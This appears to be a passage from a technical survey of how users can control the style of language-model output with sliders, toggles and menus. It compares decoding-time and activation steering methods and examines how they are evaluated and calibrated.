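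Another Delft bachelor's thesis, Coroi's *Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding* (2026), gives each user a weight for each of six kinds of toxicity, again inferred from their PRISM ratings. In every round, a classifier scores the 20 most probable tokens on all six kinds, and the software lowers each token's score by the weighted total. The weights work like six sliders that are set from the user's past ratings instead of by hand.

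Three versions of the method brought the toxicity scores of answers 15–21% closer to those of answers the users had accepted. The absolute change was tiny, with the best version reducing the average error from 0.0107 to 0.0085 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reductions also matched each user's weights, with a median similarity of 0.845, where 1 is a perfect match. But the similarity was still 0.765 when Coroi paired the reductions with another user's weights, so most of the match came from a pattern that users shared.

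In one example, steering with a classifier lowered toxicity scores as intended but also changed the content of the answer. Asked whether Islam is a peaceful religion, the unsteered model discussed conquests and violence, while the steered model described an emphasis on compassion and tolerance. The classifier also roughly halved the speed, from 30.6 tokens per second to between 13 and 15.

### Several preferences with weights

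Another signal comes from reward models, which learn from people's choices between answers and score complete answers. If one model scores formality and another scores friendliness, a user's preference can be expressed as a pair of weights, such as 0.8 for formality and 0.2 for friendliness. The aim is then an answer with a high weighted total score.

A slider allows too many combinations of weights to train a separate language model for each. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) trains a single model that takes the weights as input. Other researchers train one model per reward and combine the models afterwards. Multi-objective decoding, a 2024 method by Shi and colleagues, combines them as the text is generated. According to *Merge and Guide* (2025), the method runs all the specialised models on the same text and mixes their logits in proportions that depend on the user's weights.

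Suppose a formal model gives "Dear" a probability of 0.65, "Hello" 0.30 and "Hey" 0.05, and a friendly model gives them 0.20, 0.55 and 0.25. One way to combine the models is to average their log probabilities and rescale the results so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the simplest version, the chosen weights are the proportions used in that average. With equal weights, "Hello" leads with 0.46, followed by "Dear" at 0.41. With weights of 0.8 for formality and 0.2 for friendliness, "Dear" leads with 0.56.

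The weights must add up to one, so a user can make the email more formal only by giving friendliness less weight. That suits a single slider from "formal" to "friendly", but not two independent sliders. At the formal end, the slider uses the formal model alone, without the extrapolation that a λ above 1 allows. This avoids some of the incoherence that amplification can cause, but the text can never be more formal than training made that model.

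Every extra model takes time and memory. *Merge and Guide* reduces both by merging the models' weights, then guiding the merged model during decoding. *MATO* (2026) uses no specialised models. It runs one model with a separate prompt for each preference, raises each set of probabilities to a power, and multiplies the results together. It then multiplies that product by the probabilities from one more prompt that contains all the preferences. This last prompt lets the model process the preferences together, which simply adding influence scores does not.

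The user's weights affect the output less directly in this method. They go into the combined prompt as text, while an optimisation sets the powers, and further optimisation steps adjust the probabilities before the software draws each token. The result may suit the user better, but the effect of moving a given slider would be harder to predict.

Other methods learn a user's preference instead of having the user state it. *PAD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) guides a language model with a personalised reward model. *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (2025) first fine-tunes a small set of parameters on each user's data, then favours text that scores well under the reward implied by that training. *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues) needs no such training and uses a few examples to estimate a user's taste as a mixture of predefined attributes. Of these three, *Drift*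 would be the easiest to turn into sliders, because a user could understand what its attributes mean.

### Setting the strength automatically

All these methods leave open how strong the steering should be for a particular request. Xia and Deng (2026), in *SDA*, let a judge model decide. Their signal is the influence score F, computed for an instruction. Before generating the final answer, however, the software produces a draft, and GPT-4.1 scores it from just above 0 to 100. A formula turns the score S into an amplifying factor a:

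a = 2 · (1 / (1 + exp(1 − 100/S)) − 0.5).

A perfect draft gives a = 0, while scores of 80, 50 and 20 give 0.12, 0.46 and 0.96. On Malleable Prompting's scale, the steering strength is λ = 1 + k·a, where k is a whole number that the developer chooses. With k = 1, a perfect draft gives λ = 1, which is ordinary prompting, and a very poor draft gives a λ of almost 2. SDA also lowers the temperature for tokens where the instruction changes the probabilities most, which makes the instruction's effect on those tokens more certain.

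Xia and Deng tested eight open models and reported wins minus losses as a percentage of all comparisons. Against the unmodified models, SDA averaged 82% on a test of empathy, 28% on one of truthfulness, and 13% and 10% on two tests of harmlessness. GPT-4.1 judged the final answers and also scored the drafts, which favours SDA because it relies on those scores. The unmodified models also appear to have answered without the instruction, in which case some of the gain came from adding it.

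Measuring a draft and then correcting it could help a style slider, because the same λ can have different effects on different requests. SDA's formula would have to change first, because a draft that is too formal and one that is not formal enough could both score 40, and SDA would amplify the instruction in both cases. A slider would need a judge that measures the direction of the error as well as its size.

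The table compares the signals, including the phrase comparison that He and colleagues introduced. A control that works for any phrase a user types needs a model that can interpret the phrase. These methods use the main model for this, so the flexible options are the ones that run it several times per token.

| Signal | Training needed | New attribute on the spot? | Cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|
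| Phrase comparison (Context Steering, Malleable Prompting) | None | Yes | One main-model run, plus one per phrase |
| Word counts (SWAI) | None, but needs labelled texts | No | One main-model run and a table lookup |
| Expert and anti-expert (DExperts) | Two small models | No | One main-model run and two small-model runs |
| Respectful and hostile prompts (STEER-Away) | None | Yes, with two suitable prompts | Three main-model runs |
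| Two-label language model (GeDi) | One small model | Only new topics | One main-model run and two small-model runs |
| Prediction about the finished text (FUDGE) | One classifier per attribute | No | One main-model run and a classifier on 200 candidates |
| Whole-vocabulary classifier (CLIPer) | One small classifier | No | One main-model run and one small-model run |
| Weighted specialised models (multi-objective decoding) | One full model per reward | No | One run of each model |
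| Weighted prompts (MATO) | None | Yes | One main-model run per preference, one combined run and the optimisation |
| Instruction with automatic strength (SDA) | None | Yes | Two main-model runs, plus a draft and a judge's score for each answer |

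## Turning a stated preference into a slider, toggle or menu

To scale a phrase's influence, the software needs the task without the preference, a short directive stating the preference, and a value for λ. Users usually combine these in one request, so the software has to separate them.

### From one prompt to several widgets

Malleable Prompting uses a second language model, GPT-5.3, to turn each stated preference into a slider, toggle or menu, while the smaller Qwen3-8B writes the text. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for a concise, formal email to their boss requesting a one-week extension. The email should be two paragraphs long, with a friendly closing and no bullet points.

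GPT-5.3 first copies the phrases that express a preference, exactly as typed, and sorts them into four types, each with its own widget. The table groups the email's phrases by type, following the instructions that Zhang and colleagues wrote for the model.

| Type of attribute | Phrases in the email prompt | Widget | What the widget changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous (a matter of degree) | "concise", "formal", "friendly" | Slider | λ, from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.5 |
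| Binary (present or absent) | "No bullet point" | Toggle | λ, either 0 or 1 |
| Categorical (one of several options) | "my boss" | Dropdown menu | The wording of the prompt |
| Numeric (a quantity) | "two paragraphs", "one-week" | Stepper, with buttons to raise or lower the number | The wording of the prompt |

GPT-5.3 then separates the bare task from the slider directives, which are "Be concise", "Be formal" and "Keep the closing friendly". For a menu, the model also proposes three to five options. These must include the user's original phrase but no synonyms of it, so a menu for "my boss" might also offer "a client" or "a colleague".

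Users can overrule the sorting by highlighting any text and choosing a widget for it. They may need to, because small differences in wording can change which widget a request gets. The instructions list "beginner-friendly" as continuous and "explain like I'm five" as categorical, so the first produces a slider that scales token probabilities and the second a menu that swaps one phrase for another. Requests about length are also split, with "concise" getting a slider and "3 paragraphs" a stepper.

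### Which widgets change the decoding

Menus and steppers only reword the prompt. Zhang and colleagues chose this method for constraints that need strict adherence, such as a particular language or word count. However, if a user sets a stepper to three paragraphs, the model can still write four, because the setting only changes the prompt.

Toggles use the decoding formula, but a toggle used alone gives the same results as ordinary prompting, since λ = 1 is the same as including the directive and λ = 0 is the same as leaving it out. A user could type or delete the phrase instead, and four of the twelve participants in the study said deleting it was sometimes easier. A slider also starts at λ = 1, so a slider used alone has only the effect of its phrase until the user moves it.

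This equivalence no longer holds when several widgets are active. Suppose the email has a stepper set to two paragraphs and a toggle that asks for bullet points. With the bare task, the next token has a 0.10 probability of starting a bullet point. Adding only the bullet directive raises this to 0.80, and adding only "in two paragraphs" lowers it to 0.02. The bullet directive therefore multiplies the odds of a bullet point by 36. The software applies that factor to the two-paragraph prompt, which gives a probability of 0.42, so a bullet point is less likely than not even though the toggle is on. If the user had typed both requests, the model would have read them together and could have satisfied both, for example with a short list inside the second paragraph.

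Only part of the interface therefore offers something that typing does not. Participants in the study created 530 widgets, of which 52% were sliders, 25% toggles, and 23% menus or steppers. Most of the difference that decoding-time steering makes comes from the sliders, because only they can set an influence between none and full, or above full.

### Controls from the user or a designer

A control made from the user's own words fits the task closely, but the user has to think of the preference first. To help with this, Malleable Prompting includes a button that has GPT-5.3 add up to three preferences to the prompt. In one scenario, a request for a blog post comparing two phones becomes a request for a funny post that covers price and hardware and includes a table. Participants used this feature for 22 of the 24 first prompts they sent and accepted the additions unchanged in 17 cases, so many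 of the preferences in their prompts were suggested by a language model.

A designer can also fix the list in advance. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot for everyday planning with five two-ended dimensions, including cost (from budget to luxury) and ambiance (from touristy to hipster). For each dimension, GPT-4o wrote example answers for both ends. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to distinguish the two kinds of answer, and used its coefficients as the steering direction.

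They then tried strengths from −30 to 30 to find the range in which the preference showed without degrading the text. The user sees a slider from −100 to 100, which the software maps to that range. A fixed list has the advantage that its controls can be tested in advance, unlike a control for a phrase the user has just typed. But a fixed list can't cover every preference. The cuisine dimension, for example, runs from Asian to American, with no setting for Italian food.

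*Dynamic Prompt Middleware* (Drosos, Williams and colleagues, 2024) compared preset controls with ones that a language model generated for each prompt. Sixteen people used both to get explanations of spreadsheet formulas, Python code and other material. For a formula, the generated controls included the level of detail and the learning objective, with options such as applying the formula or troubleshooting it. On a scale from 1 (strongly prefer generated controls) to 7 (strongly prefer preset ones), the median answer was 2. But participants found the generated controls slightly more demanding and had trouble working out how each would affect the answer. Both versions only added text to the prompt, so the study did not test decoding-time steering.

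### Controls from the model's own drafts

Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, take the controls from differences among the model's own drafts. Given the same prompt 30 times, a model may produce some drafts that are stiff and others that are chatty. That difference is a candidate for a slider, even if the user never thought of it. Their system works as follows:

1. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, writes 30 drafts from one prompt at a temperature of 0.9.
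2. For each draft, the software records the activations at layer 21 of the network and averages them over the draft's tokens. Each draft becomes a single point in a space with many dimensions.
3. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the 30 points are most spread out, then the direction with the most remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. The software keeps the top three.
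4. Another model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, compares drafts from the two ends of each direction. It names the difference in one or two words and reports which end has more of it. The software flips the direction if necessary, so that moving the slider right always means more.
5. If two labels share four letters in a row, the software drops the direction with less spread.

The resulting labels were "Formality", "Enthusiasm" and "Tone" for a message celebrating a project launch, and "Vividness", "Sensory" and "Dissonance" for a description of a thunderstorm.

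Each slider runs from −1.5 to +1.5, with the unsteered draft at 0. As the model writes each token, the software changes the layer-21 activation h to

h′ = h + |h| · (α1·v1 + α2·v2 + …),

where |h| is the length of h, each v is a direction of length 1, and each α is a slider's value. At either end of a slider, the added vector is one and a half times as long as the activation itself. Mallavarapu and Gu set these limits by trying values from −3 to 3 and checking whether the outputs stayed fluent and on task. Because this is activation steering, α and λ are not comparable. A λ of 1 means the phrase as typed, while an α of 1 has no such everyday equivalent.

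If DimSteer lacks a control that a user wants, the user can type its name to create a custom dimension. Llama 3 writes a pair of opposite descriptions for the current prompt, Qwen3.5-4B runs with each one, and the difference between the average activations becomes the new steering direction. This feature weakens one argument for decoding-time steering, because DimSteer can prepare a direction for a newly typed phrase on demand, after a wait that averaged 19 seconds.

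### Do the discovered controls match what people want?

The main evidence comes from *Sampling Reveals Style* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026), a companion study of the discovery method. Mallavarapu and Gu asked eight people to list up to five "magic sliders" they would like for each of 20 prompts. They then used a phrase-similarity model to check whether the labels of the top two directions were close in meaning to these requests.

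On average, 72.8% of the labels matched a request (the method's precision). The two directions covered 43.6% of the sliders one person wanted for a prompt (its recall). People listed 3.9 sliders on average, so two directions could have covered at most 51.7%. Applying the same analysis to the text of the drafts instead of the activations gave a precision of only 38.4%, so the activations seem to contain useful information about style.

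The precision figure is probably too high. Eight people each listed about four sliders, so every label had some 31 requests it could match, and the threshold for a match was fairly loose. In a single run, precision was 62.5% at that threshold and 25% when the words had to be identical. Requests like "formality" are also common enough that one fixed pair of labels might do well on many prompts, but the study did not test this. The study took its directions from the network's second-to-last layer, whereas DimSteer uses layer 21, so the result may not carry over exactly.

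A simpler alternative is to ask a chat model for a list of controls. Mallavarapu and Gu had GPT-5.6 Luna propose three controls for each of four prompts, then showed eight new participants both sets of labels without saying where they came from. Participants chose DimSteer's set in 21 of 32 comparisons. But when they judged each label separately, they found 81% of DimSteer's useful and 84% of Luna's. Participants said 29% of DimSteer's labels were useful ones they would not have thought to ask for, compared with 17% of Luna's.

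The sample is small, and participants saw only labels, so they couldn't tell whether the sliders worked. For both workplace prompts, two of Luna's three labels were the same as DimSteer's, so a single request to a chat model gets much of the same list without generating 30 drafts. Generating the drafts seems most worthwhile for descriptive writing, where the lists differed more. The participants who later used the sliders mostly wanted the dimensions offered, but their ratings cannot show whether sampling drafts is the best way to find them.

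### What can go wrong before the first word

Some failures occur before the user presses "generate". In the email example, Zhang and colleagues give GPT-5.3 a list of three phrases to turn into directives. The list omits the ban on bullet points, but the sample answer still removes the ban from the bare task. If GPT-5.3 overlooked a phrase in practice and then followed this pattern, the user would still see the phrase in the prompt, but Qwen3-8B would never receive it.

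Even a correctly extracted phrase may affect the model in ways the user doesn't intend. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) looked for such mismatches by identifying which phrases affect a model similarly and comparing the result with people's judgements. When Mistral 7B Instruct edited texts to be "witty", they became more harassing. Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote dishonest articles when asked for "enthusiastic" ones. Both models are older, but they are about the same size as the one used in Malleable Prompting. Raising a slider would also amplify the unintended effect, as it amplified stereotypes in Context Steering.

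The label on a discovered control may not fit its direction. Principal component analysis finds whatever varies most, which may be length or layout instead of style. On DeepSeek-7B-Chat, an older model whose drafts differed mainly in structure, precision was only 35.3%. Even on Qwen3.5-4B, when people rated how well a label described the texts at its two ends, about a quarter of the ratings fell below "mostly accurate". In one example labelled "Formality", the low end begins "Hey Team!" and the high end begins "Greetings esteemed colleagues", followed by several sentences of pompous corporate language, which might surprise a user who wanted an ordinary formal message. Some labels are also too vague, such as "Tone", which doesn't indicate what moving the slider to the right will do.

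The ends of a scale can also be hard to picture. One participant in the study by Zhang and colleagues had to "test the maximum first" for attributes such as "professional" before they could make sense of the settings in between. Setting "formal" to its minimum of 0 removes the request for formality, but the model may still write formally to a boss. Similarly, turning off "No bullet point" leaves the choice of bullet points to the model rather than requesting them.

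Showing examples helps with both labels and endpoints. DimSteer displays sample text from each end of a slider, and Zhang and colleagues suggest adding something similar to theirs. Bo and colleagues tried replacing the slider with examples. Users picked the better of two answers written at different strengths, and the software then moved the strengths closer to that of the chosen answer. This was repeated two or three times.

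One participant wanted luxury, but the process settled on −75, well towards budget, and the participant had to ask for "reputable or designer options" in the chat. The procedure makes such a mistake hard to undo. Suppose the first two answers have strengths of −100 and +100, and the user slightly prefers the budget answer, perhaps because it happens to mention a nicer gift. The software then replaces +100 with 0, and every later pair lies between −100 and 0, which excludes the luxury half of the scale.

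## How closely the text follows the slider

People expect a slider to change the text more the further they move it, and by about the same amount at each step. *FreeSliders* (Ezra, Zisling and colleagues, 2025) sets out criteria for sliders that edit generated images, audio and video, and these also apply to text. Range is how far the attribute can vary. On a slider for a person's apparent age, one method might produce anyone from a young child to a centenarian, while another using the same image model might only reach people who look 70 or 80. Smoothness is how evenly the results are spaced. A slider that runs from 20 to 100 but never produces a convincing 50-year-old has a good range but isn't smooth. A third criterion, preservation, requires the rest of the picture to stay the same.

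A text slider also needs to be well calibrated. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024) built a scale to measure this in *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*. GPT-4 picked the more intense answer from each pair, and the Elo system, used in chess, converted these choices into ratings. On the anger scale, "Let's work on this issue together" rates about 860, "I'm quite upset about this" about 1,570 and "I won't tolerate this madness!" about 2,130. The ten levels of a well-calibrated control would be evenly spaced on such a scale. Zhou and colleagues also measured how much the answers at one setting varied between questions, since a slider is hard to use if the same position has a different effect each time.

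### The slope test

Zhang and colleagues tested Malleable Prompting with 100 writing prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations. They arranged 35 style attributes, such as friendly and tense, into 30 settings, ten each with one, two and three attributes active. They varied each attribute over seven levels of intensity, using values of λ between −10 and 10 for their own method and numeric instructions such as "formality: 2/7" for the comparison method, prompt-based scaling. Both methods used Qwen3-8B. An LLM judge then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly each text showed the attribute, which gave 4,200 pairs of ratings.

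They then fitted a straight line to the ratings for each attribute. The slope is the average change in judged intensity per level, so a perfect slope is 1. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the average slope was 0.61 for steering and 0.32 for numeric instructions. Over all six steps, that adds up to about 3.7 points for steering and 1.9 for numeric instructions, out of an ideal 6. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the overall slopes were 0.576 and 0.306, as reported in the paper's appendix. Their 95% confidence intervals (0.546–0.607 and 0.278–0.335) are far apart, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

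The judge is a weaker part of the evidence. Three of the researchers rated 126 of the outputs without knowing which method had produced them, and their agreement with the judge was moderate (κ = 0.41, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Random errors by the judge would make the slopes less certain but would not flatten them. If the judge rarely used the ends of its scale, the slopes of both methods would be flatter. Neither problem would easily produce a twofold difference, and the ratio was nearly the same with two judges. It is fairly safe to conclude that steering changed the texts more than numeric instructions did over the range tested.

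Zhang and colleagues also conclude that steering is better calibrated, because its slopes were on average 0.40 away from 1, compared with 0.69 for numeric instructions. But when nearly all slopes are below 1, a larger slope is automatically closer to 1, so this measure adds almost nothing to the first.

A slope is also a poor measure of smoothness. Suppose the judge gave an attribute 3 points at levels 1 to 4 and 5.85 points at levels 5 to 7. The fitted slope would be 0.61, the same as the average for steering, even though only the step from 4 to 5 changed the score. We would need the average score at each level to tell whether equal steps had equal effects.

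### Friendly, generous and warm

Steering produced a steeper slope than numeric instructions for 30 of the 35 attributes (another sentence in the appendix gives 29). The table shows the attributes the appendix singles out, five with large gains and the five for which steering did worse.

| Attribute | Slope with numeric instructions | Slope with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Immoderation | 0.27 | 1.06 |
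| Unstable | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Forgiving | 0.23 | 0.84 |
| Anger | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Active | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Warmth | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Friendly | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Agreeable | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Generous | 0.31 | −0.08 |

More people would want a writing tool to have a slider for friendliness or warmth than one for instability, but friendliness and warmth are among the attributes that steering barely moved. Each attribute had an average of about 120 pairs of ratings, or roughly 17 per level, so the individual slopes are less certain than the overall ones. Still, four of the five attributes that barely moved have similar meanings, so they probably share a cause. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the pattern, and the explanations that follow are conjecture.

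One possibility is that chat models are friendly to begin with. A text that already scores 6 out of 7 without steering can gain only one more point. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *Persona Dosing*, which used the same model. They tried to make Qwen3-8B answer with average optimism scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 100, using steering that could only add optimism. They could reach only 80, apparently because the unsteered answers already scored above 60. By contrast, ordinary prose has hardly any tension, so steering has plenty of room to increase it.

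A high starting point can't be the whole explanation, though, because numeric instructions did shift friendliness, with a slope of 0.34. The difference may come from the low end of the scale, where the instruction "friendliness: 1/7" is an explicit request for an unfriendly text, while steering at the lowest level only reverses the influence of a friendly phrase. As with Context Steering, that reversal may not produce the opposite style.

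Extreme settings may also have damaged the text. Five of the seven tested values of λ lie outside the range of −3 to 5 that He and colleagues recommend for Context Steering, and the test of Malleable Prompting reports no measure of coherence. Activation steering can also damage text. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), answers turned into gibberish once the strength exceeded 0.4 in either direction. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) found that the judged trait rose steadily with the strength, but only after excluding every setting that raised perplexity by more than half.

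Damaged text might even raise the scores for some attributes. A rambling, overwrought paragraph could well score high for "unstable", "tense" or "immoderation" and low for "generous". Ezra and colleagues noticed something similar with pictures, where degraded images sometimes scored highly for the concept they were supposed to show. But this doesn't explain why "forgiving" also gained a lot.

The mix of settings may also have affected the slopes. Only ten settings used a single attribute, so most of the 35 attributes appeared only alongside others, and slopes were lower with three sliders active than with one. If "friendly" and "generous" appeared mainly in groups of three, that would partly explain their low slopes.

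### The tested range and the slider's range

The slider that users see has seven positions and the test used seven levels, but their values differ. According to the appendix, the test levels were spaced evenly from λ = −10 to λ = 10, with level 4 at zero. The levels were therefore 3.33 apart, while the slider's positions are only 0.5 apart.

| Position | λ in the test | λ on the slider |
|---|---|---|
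| 1 | −10 | 0 |
| 2 | −6.67 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −3.33 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.33 | 2 |
| 6 | 6.67 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 10 | 3 |

The only value in both columns is 0. All the other slider positions fall between levels 4 and 5 of the test. The slopes of 0.61 and 0.576 depend heavily on negative values, which the slider leaves out, and on values two or three times its maximum, so they don't describe the control users have.

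The choice of 3 as the maximum has the same weakness. It is based on the finding that the effect levels off at about 3.33, but 3.33 was the first positive value tested. If the effect levelled off at 1.5, the test could have produced the same scores at 0, 3.33, 6.67 and 10, and the upper half of the slider would do nothing. The paper describes no tests between 0 and 3.33, so the results can't show where in that range the effect stops growing.

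The slope test also omits λ = 1, the slider's starting position, so it has no data on how much the text changes when a user moves the slider from there up to 2 or down to 0.5.

Other evidence suggests that the slider has some effect in this range. The sample texts for "enthusiastic" and "playful" differ visibly from one setting to the next. In the "playful" texts, a language model is "a super-smart digital brain" at 1 and "a super-smart gossip squad" at 3. People also noticed changes in λ in the test of Context Steering. This does not show that the steps are even, and the weak results at half strength in *DIAL* suggest that they are not. A test with texts at all seven slider positions would settle whether they are, with fairly little effort.

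Zhang and colleagues describe the sliders as "contextual control handles", whose meaning depends on the task, and say their evaluation is specific to one model. On that reading, a user can learn from a few tries what a slider does to the text they're working on, but shouldn't expect a setting of 2 to make it twice as funny as a setting of 1.

### How well words convey degree

A slider can be useful without being perfect, because the alternative is an instruction that uses an adverb such as "slightly". Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, tested ten such adverbs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. The model received an instruction such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and had to set the share of working time as a number. Tabach ran each adverb 30 times at a temperature of 0 and 30 times at 0.7.

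At a temperature of 0, the ten words produced only five distinct median values. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50%, with no variation between runs. "Moderately" gave 45%, less than "slightly", perhaps because the model interpreted it as a request for restraint. The stronger words gave between 60% and 70%, with "drastically" and "dramatically" both at 70%. The output therefore reflected the difference between weak and strong words, but few of the finer differences.

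When the prompt also gave the current share, the starting value had far more influence than the word. From a start of 0% or 5%, strong words raised the share by about 40 percentage points more than weak ones did. From 50% the gap was 5 points, and from 75% all ten words led to the same answer, 80%. From 89% the model made no change in 121 of 300 runs, mostly with stronger words. Some of this makes sense, since a high share has less room to grow. But a person who learned the effect of "significantly" from one starting value would be wrong about its effect from another.

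The study tested numbers rather than prose, and Tabach ranked the ten words without checking the ranking against people's judgements, so the results are only indirectly relevant to style. They do match the complaint of the study participant who could not use adverbs to get a text cut by half.

When the prompt gave an exact share in Tabach's control runs, the model set that share every time. Exact numbers help less with style because "formality: 2/7" has no defined meaning, unlike a share of 60%. This is probably one reason numeric instructions had such a shallow slope in the test of Malleable Prompting.

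Prompting can work better than that test suggests if the descriptions are chosen well. Zhou and colleagues tried 20 descriptions for each attribute on each model and kept the ten that gave the most even scale. With GPT-4, the average calibration error for formality was 0.73 with these selected descriptions and 1.75 with a fixed list running from "extremely not" to "extremely". The best descriptions differed between models and were sometimes strange. For the fourth-lowest level of formality, the best one for GPT-4 was "highly inappropriate". With the selected descriptions, prompting calibrated about as well as activation steering, or better. The models are old, but this selection method needs no access to a model's internals and would work on any current assistant.

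Newer work also favours prompting for single attributes. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026) tested humour, persuasiveness, clarity, politeness, assertiveness and formality, and found that prompts gave sensible fine-grained calibration for each one alone. Prompts can also define the levels. *SAC* (2025) scores personality traits from 1 to 5 by averaging several aspects of intensity, such as how often a trait shows and how deep it goes, and uses the same rubric to ask a model for a given level. A prompt that explained each of the seven levels this way would have been a stronger baseline for Malleable Prompting than a bare "2/7".

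### Correcting an uneven slider

An uneven response is fixable if someone measures it first. In *Persona Dosing*, a user requests an average trait score between 0 and 100, and the software looks up the strength that produces it. The strength belongs to a small trained network that alters the model's activations, so its values are not comparable with λ. The calibration has three steps:

1. The model answers ten questions, ten times each, at 13 strengths from 0 to 3, and GPT-4.1-mini scores how strongly each answer shows the trait.
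2. The software fits a curve to the average scores that never falls as the strength rises.
3. For a request of 60, it picks the lowest strength at which the curve reaches 60.

The table gives results for four of the seven traits on Qwen3-8B, measured on ten new questions. Each cell shows the average score, with the strength in brackets.

| Trait | Request: 20 | Request: 40 | Request: 60 | Request: 80 |
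|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humorous | 21.0 (1.61) | 38.3 (1.91) | 63.1 (2.97) | out of reach |
| Sycophantic (flattering) | 12.9 (0.40) | 37.1 (1.11) | 56.3 (1.49) | 80.5 (2.20) |
| Impolite | 29.4 (2.00) | 50.3 (2.44) | 61.8 (2.86) | out of reach |
| Optimistic | out of reach | out of reach | out of reach | 87.3 (0.42) |

Humour shows why a slider shouldn't set the strength directly. Raising humour to 20 takes more than half the range of strengths, the next 20 points take only 0.30 more, and the 20 after that take another 1.06. On an uncorrected slider, the user would see little change at first and then a sudden jump. With the correction, the average error was 6.2 points on the 20 of 28 requests that were within reach, which would be accurate enough for most writing. The other eight requests could not be met, and respacing a slider cannot extend its range.

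Jin and colleagues also calibrated a simpler kind of activation steering that adds a fixed direction, and got an average error of 8.2 points on nine of 12 requests. The calibration evidently doesn't depend on their trained network, so developers could try it on λ. It has to be repeated for each trait and model. After some further training of the network, a request for 60 on flattery needed a strength of 0.87 instead of 1.49.

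Ezra and colleagues respace their sliders in a similar way. They try strengths of 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 to find where a concept stops getting stronger, and divide the concept score by the distance from the original picture so that a ruined image doesn't count as progress. They then fit a curve and choose new steps that look equally large. This raised their overall score, which combines range, smoothness and preservation, from 3.04 to 3.56 for images and from 1.83 to 2.58 for audio. The process took 390 generated samples and 31 minutes per concept.

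That much work is acceptable for a fixed set of sliders, which a developer can calibrate once, but not for a phrase a user has just typed. A compromise that takes less work might be to generate a few texts at different values of λ, have a judge model score them, and roughly respace the slider using the scores.

Even a calibrated slider is accurate only on average, whereas a user sees one text at a time. In an example from Jin and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B responds to the opinion that smartphones have made people worse at handling boredom. Requests for flattery scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 produced answers that scored 14.6, 83.4, 85.9 and 84.3, so for this question the slider worked almost like a toggle. Over many answers, the average score for a request of 40 was 38.1.

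Correcting individual texts requires checking each one as it is written. A λ of 2 applies the same multiplier whether the draft so far is stiff or already very funny. In *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) treat the user's setting as a target. They train a small network to predict the finished answer's score from the model's activations partway through. If the prediction misses the target, the software adjusts the activations to bring the prediction closer before the model writes the next token. On two small models, this method hit the requested combination of scores more often than prompting and other steering methods did. The attributes included complexity and verbosity, each scored from 0 to 4. Training the predictor takes thousands of scored texts, so this method too works only for attributes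 chosen in advance.

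## What else changes when one slider moves

A slider that raises formality by exactly the requested amount can still make an email longer or colder. In Malleable Prompting, the slider scales a phrase's whole influence score, F. If "Be enthusiastic" makes exclamation marks, extra adjectives and longer sentences more likely, raising λ strengthens all three effects.

In the sample posts about a campus sustainability event, raising λ from 0 to 3 lengthens the post from 37 words to 51 and adds two exclamation marks. The exclamation marks are arguably part of sounding enthusiastic, but the user didn't ask for the extra 14 words, which could push the post over a tight word limit.

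Moving a style slider can also change the content. In the "playful" explanation of language models, the version at λ = 0 warns that a model may produce incorrect or biased information. The excerpts at 1, 2 and 3 don't include this warning, and the one at 3 lists being unable to fold your laundry as a limitation. λ = 1 is ordinary prompting, so the warning disappeared before any amplification. Zhang and colleagues describe higher settings as preserving the underlying content, which fits the event post better than this explanation. They also acknowledge that attributes such as "funny" and "professional" cannot be fully separated.

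One slider sets how much of this mixture the text gets, but not its proportions. A user could add a "concise" slider to counter the extra length, but that has side effects too and might remove some of the enthusiastic adjectives.

### Counting the same effect twice

With several sliders, the software adds the influence scores as if the phrases had nothing in common. In an invented example, "be friendly" and "be warm" each multiply the odds that a sentence ends with an exclamation mark by 4, compared with a prompt that has no style phrase. Typed together, they would probably multiply the odds by little more than 4, because they mean nearly the same thing, but adding their influence scores multiplies the odds by 16. With both sliders at 3, each phrase multiplies the odds by 4³ = 64, and together they multiply them by 4,096.

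| Slider setting | Exclamation marks with "friendly" alone | With "friendly" and "warm" at the same setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 8% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 84% |
| 3 | 57% | 99% |

Two overlapping sliders at 1 have the same effect here as one slider at 2. Adding a near-synonym therefore amplifies the style even if the user leaves both sliders at their starting position.

The software double counts because it compares each phrase with the same bare task. It could instead measure the influence of "be warm" with "be friendly" already in the prompt, which would count only what "be warm" adds. But the scores would then depend on which phrase came first.

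Other steering methods have similar trouble with combinations. *ORBIT* (2026) notes that when several activation-steering directions are added together, the ones with the largest magnitudes dominate. *ECO Decoding* (2025) points out that for decoding-time methods with fixed strengths, the number of combinations to search grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Three sliders with seven positions each have 343 combinations. *ECO Decoding* instead varies the strengths from token to token, depending on how evenly the probabilities are spread.

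In the slope test of Malleable Prompting, where the ideal slope is 1, control did weaken as the number of active attributes grew.

| Active attributes | Slope with numeric instructions | Slope with steering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.741 |
| 2 | 0.306 | 0.711 |
| 3 | 0.259 | 0.432 |

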